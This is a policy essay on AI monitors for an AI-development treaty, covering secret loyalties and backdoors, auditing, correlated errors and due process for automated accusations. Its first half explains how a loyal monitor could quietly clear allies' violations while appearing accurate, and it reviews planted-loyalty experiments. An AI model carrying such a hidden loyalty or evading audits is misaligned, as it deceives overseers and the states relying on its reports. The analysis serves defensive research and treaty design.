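A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under conditions known to whoever planted it. The attacker usually chooses both the condition and the response in advance. For example, a monitoring AI might report "no violation" whenever a certain code appears in a site's paperwork. Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a hidden loyalty instead gives the model a general goal, such as helping a certain government, and the model works out how to pursue it in each case. The two can overlap, since a password might activate a loyalty.

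Open bias is easier to oppose than a secret loyalty. If a treaty's published rules exempted military sites from the AI's monitoring, governments could object or refuse to sign. Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer discloses, but not with secret ones. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider even a secretly planted political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. They consider basic backdoors more worrying and secret loyalties the most worrying. They judged that models were not yet aware and independent enough to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might be soon.

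A planted loyalty has a human beneficiary, who may have money, a high office or an army, whereas a misaligned model's goal is unintended and could be almost anything. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that having a beneficiary limits what the AI would do, since an AI serving a chief executive has no reason to kill everyone, including the chief executive. A secret loyalty therefore mainly adds to the risk of concentrated power. It can also add to misalignment risk, because an attacker who doesn't fully control what the model learns may hand power to a system with some other goal. The same essay suggests that many attackers would accept a 90 percent chance of AI takeover in exchange for a 10 percent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

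Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties by how broad the conditions are that activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. In a monitoring AI, the extremes might look like this:

| | One fixed action | Actions of the model's own choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only after a signal** | Clears any site whose file contains a code word | After a password, helps whoever gave it in any way available |
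| **Active in every case** | Lowers the estimated probability of a violation whenever an ally owns the site | Works out in each case what would help the principal most |

Researchers have shown that the narrow kinds of hidden loyalty are feasible. It is still unclear whether anyone could reliably build the kind in the bottom right corner with current methods.

### A monitor with an excellent record

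Suppose a monitoring AI covers 2,000 sites, and 40 of them break the limit in one year. Allies of the company that built the AI own three of the 40. The AI clears those three and reports the other 37. Inspectors visit the 37 sites and confirm every finding, so the AI appears to make no false accusations. Even someone who knew about all 40 violations would calculate a detection rate of 92.5 percent, which would be very good for an honest system.

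The inspectors could also visit some of the 1,963 sites the AI cleared. If they picked 100 at random, they would have only about a 15 percent chance of finding any of the three violations. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would have to visit about 1,240 sites, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save them. If they found a violation, they would probably treat the AI's failure to report it as an ordinary mistake.

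Each case would also look reasonable on its own. If an ally owned the disused smelter, the AI could put the probability of a violation at 60 percent instead of 85 and suggest that the building was a cryptocurrency mine. An analyst who checked would find this plausible, because the satellite evidence is ambiguous. The favoritism would show only in the pattern. If an honest system missed three of the 40 violations at random, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 9,880. But to notice this, somebody would have to know about all the violations and who the builder's friends were.

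### Who could plant a loyalty

A company's leaders have the easiest access to a model's training. A chief executive can order a change to it, limit who knows and exempt the project from the usual security checks. A more junior insider would have to hide the change from colleagues, but may understand the training system better than the chief executive. A foreign state could steal an employee's login or recruit the employee. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model.

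A monitoring AI shared by many countries would be an unusually valuable target. An attacker who gave a commercial chatbot a hidden loyalty might influence its users, but one who did the same to a shared monitor could decide which governments can secretly build frontier AI. Every member country would also receive the same clean report, so none would have reason to investigate. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any given monitor. If five countries share one, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of hiding a project from all of them. If each country runs its own monitor and the attempts to corrupt them are independent, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one monitor is corrupt rises to 41 percent, and a corrupt monitor could falsely report violations at innocent sites.

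A loyalty might also outlast the model that first had it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then interfere with the training of its successors. A monitoring AI could do this if its operators used it to build or check its replacement.

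### Grok and its owner's opinions

The best-known example of undisclosed favoritism in a public AI product was probably an accident. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a chatbot that sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the chatbot whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. It searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel." Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine." When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the two sides despite the one-word limit.

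Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but was built by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

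If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody planted one. But a monitoring AI would also have information about who built it, and could favor its builder without anyone intending it to. Because loyalties can arise by accident, someone caught planting one could blame the training process. Users noticed Grok's behavior within days only because the product displayed its searches.

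*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that researchers planted loyalties in research models and that outside audits failed to detect them.

### Tracking what goes into the model

Forethought describes three levels of protection against hidden loyalties. At the strongest, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from replacing the model after the audit. At the middle level, it does all of this except track the data. At the weakest, it only audits the model. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were still at the weakest level, and it doubts that the middle level would be enough in the long run.

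An agreement's members could check much of this with hashes, the short codes that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centers. Each member would keep the hash of the approved model and compare it with the hash of the model in use. They would have to do the same for the model's instructions. In February 2025, somebody added a line to Grok's system prompt telling the model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted the line because xAI makes the prompt public, according to Fortune (2025).

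Good records also help auditors who already suspect something. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites an experiment in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that instilled it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, checks of the training data reliably found the altered examples. Kwon expects a loyalty that works across many situations to require more altered data than a simple backdoor, which would give filters more chances to catch it.

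Models can pick up a preference from data that shows no visible trace of it, so filtering the data may not catch it. The experiments Kwon describes transferred simple attitudes, such as fondness for a country. Nobody knows whether a strategic loyalty could spread the same way.

Complete records would also expose the developer's training methods to inspectors. Members could base the monitoring AI on an older or smaller model whose developer was willing to let inspectors see all the data. This AI would be easier to trust but probably worse at finding violations.

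### Rules that bind the chief executive

Security rules that protect a company from outsiders and junior staff do little good if its leaders can exempt themselves. Kwon and colleagues want AI companies to control access to training on a "zero-trust" basis, which means nobody gets access merely because of rank. They explicitly apply this to executives. A company could require at least two people to approve each change and keep a log that nobody inside the company can edit.

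xAI's experience shows how easily such rules fail. One of its founders said that an employee had made the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, Grok's answers began to include theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had got around its review process. The company promised further checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Both were crude changes to written instructions, and the public noticed their effects quickly. A change to a model's training would leave no suspicious sentence for users to find.

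A chief executive could also dismiss an employee who refused to approve a change, or appoint a second approver who wouldn't object. So the logs would have to go to somebody the executive can't dismiss, such as engineers from other member countries. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, there may be fewer colleagues to object. But a person would still have to tell those systems what to do, so the logs should also include executives' instructions to AI.

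*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that defenders can also use the threat of punishment to deter people from planting loyalties, whereas they can't deter a training process from producing misalignment. An employee who plants a loyalty can lose their career or go to prison. The threat is weaker against a foreign intelligence service, and weaker still against a head of government who controls the prosecutors.

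### Testing for favoritism

Auditors who look for misalignment don't know which goal they are looking for, but those who look for a loyalty can start with a list of the governments, companies and officials that somebody might plausibly want a monitoring AI to favor. They can then give the AI the same case file several times and change only the owner. If the AI gives the smelter 85 percent under most names and 60 percent under one, the auditors have reason to investigate. They would need matched controls, meaning owners otherwise similar to the suspected principal, because an honest system might properly be more suspicious of a company with past violations.

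This test detects strong favoritism well. Suppose the AI normally flags 90 percent of a set of staged violations but only 60 percent when a certain ally owns the site. About 30 files under each name would usually reveal the difference. If the rate for the ally is 88 percent, auditors could need nearly 4,000 files under each name. If they test 200 possible principals and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, they should expect about ten false alarms even if the system has no hidden loyalties.

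Auditors can miss a hidden loyalty even when they know whom it serves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors did better once they knew the principal, but still detected few of the loyalties. A model capable enough to scheme might also recognize a test, and if only a password activates the loyalty, naming the principal in a test may not reveal it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurements of auditing. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, which used another AI to generate many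 varied prompts. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and the average for the hardest group was 22 percent. The investigator started with no particular suspicion, though, so its task was harder than checking a model for loyalty to each principal on a list.

A newer method lets auditors test for a suspected hidden behavior without knowing what triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on obvious examples of the behavior while letting only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the hidden behavior picks it up more readily than one that doesn't. They built five models with hidden behaviors and five matched controls. Ten kinds of ordinary test failed to tell the two groups apart, but the new method succeeded for all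 five behaviors. It also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the original model. One of the seven behaved in a way that resembled loyalty, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

Auditors could train copies of a monitoring AI on examples of sparing Chinese sites, American sites or those of a particular company, and see whether they learned one kind of favoritism unusually fast. But Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and their largest model had 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Auditors would also need the developer's cooperation to retrain a copy of the monitor.

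### Looking inside the model

Auditors could also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. A loyal model must represent its principal and give that principal's interests special weight. Kwon suggests looking for this special treatment, and for signs that a model considered helping its principal and decided the moment was wrong. Such signs might appear even if the model had never acted on its loyalty.

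These tools have a mixed record so far. On the easiest group of models that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that resisted questioning better, they lowered it by almost four points, apparently because the investigator had trouble telling useful signals from noise. In one case, a tool showed that a model was processing ideas about AI regulation, and the investigator found the model's hidden bias against regulation in eight of 16 attempts instead of one. A hidden loyalty in a monitoring AI may be harder to find this way, because the AI needs detailed knowledge of governments and companies to do its job. Auditors would have to distinguish knowing a lot about a government from favoring it.

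Designers could instead remove the names before the AI sees a file. A system that receives only electricity readings and cable speeds has little basis for favoring anyone. This would work fairly well for monitoring declared sites, but not for finding hidden ones, where location, shipping records and ownership are among the most useful clues.

### A second monitor from another supplier

A loyalty planted in one company's model probably won't be in a competitor's. Members could therefore run two monitoring AIs from different suppliers and investigate whenever the AIs' findings differ. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several vendors and get evaluation tools from someone other than the maker of the system they are testing.

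This gives less protection if the two systems make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Counting suppliers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

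Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for shared mistakes. If two monitors each miss a proportion *p* of violations and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the proportion that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of violations and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same violation 1 percent of the time. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, errors had a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those values, both monitors would miss 4.2 percent of violations if they came from the same family and 3.3 percent if they came from different families. Changing suppliers would therefore help, but much less than making the errors independent. The models in the experiments judged simple factual claims, and pairs from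 different families accepted the same false claim 8.9 percent of the time. Pairs from the same family did so 9.8 or 8.4 percent of the time, depending on how the models were read, so the benefit of using different families was small and inconsistent.

These results show that using two suppliers won't remove ordinary errors, but the second monitor could still help a lot against a hidden loyalty. If the first monitor always spares an ally and the second is honest, the second would still catch 90 percent of the ally's violations. Someone would then have to notice the pattern among the ordinary disagreements. With a correlation of 0.26, two honest monitors would disagree on 13 percent of real violations, or about five of the 37 in the earlier example that didn't involve allies. The allies' three violations would probably add two or three more disagreements. Members should therefore record disagreements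 by owner and check whether one monitor keeps clearing the same owners' violations.

The suppliers would also need to be politically independent. Two American companies might sell very different models, but the US government could pressure both companies. One American and one Chinese monitor would be harder for any single government to corrupt, although each government might trust only its own country's monitor. Different developers may also train on some of the same public data, so a single act of tampering with that data could affect both models.

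### How addressable the threat is

Kwon and colleagues call the threat addressable mainly because every secret loyalty has a principal, which gives defenders something specific to look for. An attacker also has to enter the training process somewhere, and can leave traces in logs and data. Defenders don't have these advantages against misalignment. But an attacker, unlike a training process, can learn which tests a model will face and prepare for them, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out.

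The threat looks most manageable when an honest company is defending itself against an employee or a foreign spy. If the attacker is the company's leader or its government, defense looks much harder because the attacker may control the logs, the auditors and the choice of a second supplier. Kwon and colleagues say secret loyalties require technical solutions, but most of these work only if someone outside the attacker's control runs them.

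Rival governments would each have a strong motive to check a treaty's monitoring AI for the other's tampering. The AI would also have a narrow job, so auditors could test it on thousands of realistic case files, whereas they can't test a general-purpose chatbot on every conversation it might have. But some protections that work for other AI systems would help less. One that Banerjee and Aarne include is AI control, which accepts that a model may be corrupt and tries to block its harmful actions as they happen. This could stop a monitor from locking an innocent company's chips. But if the monitor protects whoever it is secretly loyal to by failing to report a violation, there is no action to block.

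No defense can be relied on heavily yet. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main approaches significantly underdeveloped, and they doubt that companies will invest enough in them without government help. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that audits of a model's outward behavior could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. By May, research on planted loyalties suggested that this was too optimistic, at least for narrow ones. The problem might be "addressable" by determined governments with several years of work, but an agreement that relied on a single AI monitor today would be very risky.

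### Experiments with planted loyalties

Forethought proposes contests in which one team tries to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI and a second team tries to find it. Whenever one side wins, the other gets time to improve, and the organizers adjust what each side can see and do. The aim is to find the least burdensome set of protections that lets the second team win reliably.

Governments could adapt this for a monitoring AI. Suppose they make 100 copies of a prototype, and a team from one country secretly plants loyalties in half of them. A team from a rival country then examines all 100. If the second team finds 48 of the 50 altered copies with complete training records but only 20 without them, negotiators will know that the records are worth some loss of secrecy. They would also need to count how many clean copies the team wrongly flagged. Governments could publish these rates but keep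 the methods secret to avoid helping real attackers.

The contests would have to include loyalties that let the model choose its own actions, the most dangerous and least studied kind. Lamerton and Kwon, who run a research program on secret loyalties, want researchers to understand how such models behave before catastrophic loyalties become possible. Researchers also need to find out whether data that looks harmless can instill a strategic loyalty, or only simple preferences. If it can instill a strategic loyalty, records of training data would protect much less well than they now appear to.

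It would be simpler to test whether diverse monitoring AIs miss different violations. Governments could stage the same hidden violations for an American and a Chinese monitoring AI, then count how many both missed. If the two systems mostly failed at the same sites, adding a third supplier would probably help less than sending more human inspectors.

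## Whether an accused developer could contest an automated finding

Even a monitoring AI with no hidden loyalties would flag innocent developers. If violations are rare, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 computing jobs, of which 10 break the limit. It catches 95 percent of the violations and flags 0.5 percent of the permitted jobs. Inspectors would receive nine or ten real violations and about 500 false alarms, so about 2 percent of the flags would be right. An official who hears that the monitor is "95 percent accurate" might assume that a flagged developer is 95 percent likely to be guilty.

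A second check can make accusations much more reliable. If it confirms 95 percent of the real violations it receives and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms, about nine violations and five false alarms would remain, and 64 percent of the accusations would be correct.

This works only if the second check makes its own mistakes. If both checks run on the same model, whatever fooled the first will probably fool the second. Let *a* be the first check's false-alarm rate, *b* the second's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The second check then passes this share of the first one's false alarms:

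*b* + *ρ*√(*b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) / *a*).

With no correlation, the share is *b*, or 1 percent. With the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between different model families, it is about 37 percent.

| | Real violations | False alarms | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| Second check, unrelated errors | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| Second check, correlation of 0.26 | 9 | 187 | 5% |
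| Second check is a copy of the first | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |

The results also depend on how often developers cheat, which nobody knows. If 100 of the 100,000 jobs were violations, instead of 10, about 16 percent of the jobs flagged by a single check would be real violations.

### What people review now

A human reviewer is the obvious choice for an independent second check, but AI companies currently use human review very sparingly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week. People read about 50 of them, after other AI systems have filtered and summarized the flags. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors escalate between one in 10,000 and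 one in 100,000 internal coding sessions for review.

These monitors look for misbehaving AI agents, and a false alarm doesn't lead to a fine, so light review may be reasonable. Enforcers of a development limit could review each flag much more thoroughly. If an analyst needs three days to check a flag, 500 flags take 1,500 working days, or about seven analysts for a year. Even if the 100,000 jobs were a single week's total, about 350 analysts could keep up. A sudden surge would be harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear if reviewers together read 50 a week.

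It is also unclear how many mistakes the reviewers would catch. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review these monitors' findings, but they cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favor, and the people it advised chose that option 86 percent of the time. A reviewer who starts with an AI's well-written case against a developer may approve it just as readily. Reviewers could instead examine the raw evidence and record their own view before seeing the AI's conclusion.

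### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan has already tried automated accusation on a large scale. In 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had gone deep into debt during the recession, and that auditors had found it was missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties. MiDAS could decide a case without any employee looking at it. The state could then demand up to four times the allegedly fraudulent amount and take it from people's wages and tax refunds.

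The usual figure for the system's error rate is 93 percent, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from an early review of some of the cases. The complete review, described in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), produced a somewhat lower figure. Officials reexamined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that involved an investigator. Human involvement may have helped, or investigators may have received different kinds of cases, but their involvement did not reliably prevent wrong findings.

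Many of the errors came from averaging wages, which accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in one batch, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and properly claims benefits for the other nine weeks. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. Averaging that total over 13 weeks makes it look as if she earned $400 a week while claiming to be out of work. A monitoring AI could make a similar mistake if its only data were the total number of operations a data center performed in a quarter, because hundreds of small, permitted jobs would look like one large, forbidden run.

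In most of the cases that officials reversed in the complete review, the computer had correctly identified an overpayment, but the claimant had not intended to commit fraud. Enforcers of an AI limit would face the same difficulty. If a laboratory exceeded a threshold because an engineer miscounted its chips, enforcers could measure the excess correctly but wrongly accuse the laboratory of secretly building a forbidden model.

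People in Michigan could appeal, and those who did usually won. Michigan Public (2016) reported the state auditor's finding that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. But only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7 percent, went through appeals. People had 30 days to contest a finding, and many never received notice of it. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Teddy Broe said that the agency had sent his notices to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. Three months later, it declared its own finding void.

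The agency stopped using the computer alone to decide cases in August 2015. In January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement to halt collections until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state refunded more than $20.8 million after its reviews. A separate lawsuit over the damage to people's lives led to a $20 million settlement after more than eight years, and a court approved it in January 2024. By then, Carr writes, some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The settlement covered only about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people Carr estimates were wrongly accused. One reason was a 2019 ruling on time limits, which excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

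A large AI company would have far better lawyers than an unemployed worker, although a university laboratory or a small startup might not. Good lawyers wouldn't fix the other weakness in Michigan's system, which was that each appeal dealt with only one person. If 92 percent of appeals against a detector's findings succeed, the detector is probably also wrong about most people who don't appeal. An appeals body for automated findings would therefore need the power to suspend the detector and reopen old cases, as well as to clear whoever had appealed.

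### Hearings and courts in the European Union

The EU already has a procedure for contesting findings against AI developers. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the act, according to *Recital 169*.

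The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company at least 21 days to reply to the findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, can normally read the whole unredacted file, but they can't show it to the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

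These protections have gaps that matter for automated findings. The outside experts have no right to the Commission's internal documents, and it is unclear whether these would include a monitoring AI's instructions and thresholds. The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would record how evaluators used its model. This stops the company from preparing for the test, but may also leave it unable to reconstruct a test it thinks went wrong.

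If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and what appears at first sight to be an infringement, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The company can't yet read the file at that point. The provision sets no time limit on such an order.

The procedure may not apply to the cases that matter most for a development limit. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that are still in development or used only within a company.

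### The man on the UN's list

An international AI agency might not answer to any court. The UN Security Council also answered to no court when it put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of Osama bin Laden's associates in October 2001. The EU froze his assets, as the UN required, and neither body told him what the evidence was.

In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on Kadi's assets because he had never had a chance to answer the accusation against him. Tridimas (2009), in *Terrorism and the ECJ*, explains that the court treated Security Council resolutions as binding in international law but refused to let them override the EU's own protection of fundamental rights. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. He won again in 2013, when the court said that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has a solid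 factual basis, and must decide without any evidence the authorities won't show them. By then the UN had taken him off its sanctions list, after 11 years.

Partly because of such cases, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people on the list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the person and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the full Security Council. By February 2018, 57 requests had been granted and 17 refused. This suggests that many people would have stayed on the list for no good reason without an independent review. It doesn't prove that the 57 original listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified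 now, and people can cut their ties with a terrorist group.

An AI treaty could create a similar office, but the office would have to be much larger. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) counted 108 completed cases in about 14 years, or roughly eight a year. At that rate, reviewing the 500 false alarms in the first example would take more than 60 years.

Kadi's victories also depended on a strong, independent court that could annul the sanctions against him. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused government five days to explain itself, but a company would have to rely on its government to argue for it. If national courts could overturn findings made under the treaty, as the EU's courts annulled the sanctions on Kadi, a rival state might suspect that the judges were protecting a company from their own country. Americans would probably have little faith in a Chinese court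 that cleared a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese distrust of an American court that cleared an American laboratory is just as likely.

### Blocking an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members stop an unfounded accusation at an earlier stage. When one member demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member Executive Council blocks it within 12 hours. To block it, three quarters of all council members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. After an inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused the procedure and should pay some of the costs.

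The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, instead requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an on-site inspection. That protects the accused better, but a country with enough allies on the council could keep inspectors out.

For AI, the chemical rule seems the better starting point, because an inspection can correct a false alarm fairly easily. The owner of the disused smelter could clear up a mistaken finding in an afternoon by showing inspectors that the building houses a cryptocurrency mine. But the rule needs a council with many members. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China would at first be the only members, so if one accused the other and neither could vote, nobody could block the inspection.

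### Secrets and deadlines

Developers can't answer an accusation properly without knowing the evidence behind it, but disclosing that evidence can show violators how to hide. If inspectors explained which pattern in a chip's power supply had triggered Kimpson's detector, the next operator could smooth it out. A state could even run a series of harmless but odd-looking jobs, wait for the accusations, and learn from the disclosed evidence what the monitor detects. When the evidence comes from a spy or an intercepted call, disclosure could also make the source useless or, in the spy's case, get them killed.

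Some of the secrecy is unnecessary, though. Inspectors could tell a developer which site they suspect, on which dates, and roughly how many operations they think the run used, without revealing how the detector works. The developer could then check its records from those days for a faulty meter or a mislabeled job. If the site is hidden, however, disclosing that inspectors know its address might expose a source.

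There is also no time to hold a hearing before stopping a swarm of agents that is attacking other people's computers. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI needed another two and a half hours to stop the run.

A forbidden training run is usually slower. The smelter's chips would take about 72 days to reach a limit of 10^26 operations. If the monitor detected them after two weeks, the owner could have the EU's 21 days to reply and inspectors would still have more than a month to act. But the same chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in about 17 hours. A stricter limit therefore gives an accused developer less time to contest a finding before the suspected harm is done.

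Governments may also act on a finding before the accused can answer it, and a later appeal cannot undo a military strike. Israel, for example, began bombing Iran the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations.

### Pausing first and arguing later

Enforcers could take a reversible step, such as pausing a training run, while the developer contests the finding. Training programs regularly save their progress, so an operator can usually resume a paused run with little lost work. A narrower order could require the operator only to preserve its records and keep the finished model on site.

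Such orders are tolerable only if most accusations are correct. If enforcers paused every job that the single monitor in the first example flagged, they would stop about 53 innocent jobs for each real violation. After an independent second check, they would stop about one innocent job for every two violations. They would also have to distinguish training from commercial service, because a hospital can't make up later for a week without its AI system.

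A pause can also do permanent damage even if it can formally be reversed. A company that can't release its model for three months may lose its customers to a competitor. Kadi's assets were frozen, not confiscated, but he couldn't use them freely for a decade. Pauses should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after 14 days, unless somebody independent of the monitor has examined the evidence and renewed them. But an appeal shouldn't lift a pause by itself, or a violator could finish a training run by appealing repeatedly.

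Security-cleared advocates are a partial answer to the secrecy problem. In some British national security cases, a special advocate sees the secret evidence and challenges it for the accused, but normally can't discuss the case with them after seeing it. The EU's outside experts have a similar role. The British courts ruled in 2009 that people under severe restrictions must at least be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

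The arrangement would be awkward in AI cases because the innocent explanation is often technical. Suppose an advocate sees that a detector flagged six hours of steady power use. An engineer at the site might know that the staff were testing new chips, but the advocate couldn't ask about those six hours without hinting at what the detector had flagged. Two rival states would also have to agree on whom to trust with the evidence. A Chinese company would have little confidence in an advocate cleared by the CIA, so the advocates would probably have to come from other countries. Some would probably also need to understand data centers.

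At declared sites, developers could sometimes prove their innocence without seeing the secret evidence. If a site had the recording devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose, its operator could submit its records for the disputed period to be checked against the stored hashes, and the inspectors would never have to explain their suspicion. This seems more promising than an advocate, but it puts the burden of proof on the accused. It would also be unfair to an operator who had lost records in an ordinary disk failure, and it can't help the owner of a site that never had the devices.

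Compensation for mistaken pauses would help innocent developers and give enforcers a reason to be careful. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a week-long pause at a site with 40,000 chips wastes about $13 million. If every flagged site were that large, mistakenly pausing five would cost the agency about $67 million and pausing 500 would cost $6.7 billion, so paying for a good second check would clearly save money.

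But compensation would deter carelessness better than deliberate abuse. A government that wanted to delay a rival for three months might consider $170 million of public money well spent. Compensation also requires someone to establish that the finding was wrong, and Michigan's victims waited years for that. Large companies such as Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply chain risk in 2026, can afford to fight even their own government, but a startup might close before it was paid.

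It is still unsafe to base irreversible action on an automated finding. Before a cyberattack or a military strike, enforcers could at least require that people had checked the evidence and that the accused had refused an inspection. Refusal is stronger evidence of a violation than an anomaly in a power reading, because an innocent developer can usually clear itself by allowing the inspection. But it isn't proof, because a state may also refuse for fear that the inspectors are spies.

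### Mock accusations

Governments could test the whole process, from the flag to the appeal, before anyone's business depended on it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws among AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fake weapons onto its staff's X-ray screens. To test enforcement of a development limit, governments would also need to plant permitted jobs that look like violations, such as a chip test that resembles training. They could then measure how often accused developers cleared themselves, how long it took, and whether they did better with an advocate or with recorded hashes.

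A second trial could measure how much disclosure helps violators. One team would try to hide a training run after reading the evidence from past cases, and another would try without it. If both teams escaped detection equally often, inspectors could safely show the accused much more of the evidence. If the informed team did far better, the organizers could remove one kind of evidence at a time to find out which kind had helped.

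The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure. Among 10,000 jobs known to be permitted, a monitor with a rate of 0.5 percent should flag about 50, and one with a rate of 1 percent about 100. Running the second check on those same flags would show whether its errors are independent of the monitor's. The true number of violations is much harder to establish. To rule out a violation rate of one in 10,000, as in the first example, with 95 percent confidence, inspectors would have to audit about 30,000 randomly chosen jobs thoroughly and find no violations.

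The EU may provide evidence sooner. When a company first challenges an interim order under the AI Act, the case will show how quickly a court can review such an order and how much of the Commission's technical evidence the company's experts can see.

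## Whether the power to stop AI projects would be used for other ends

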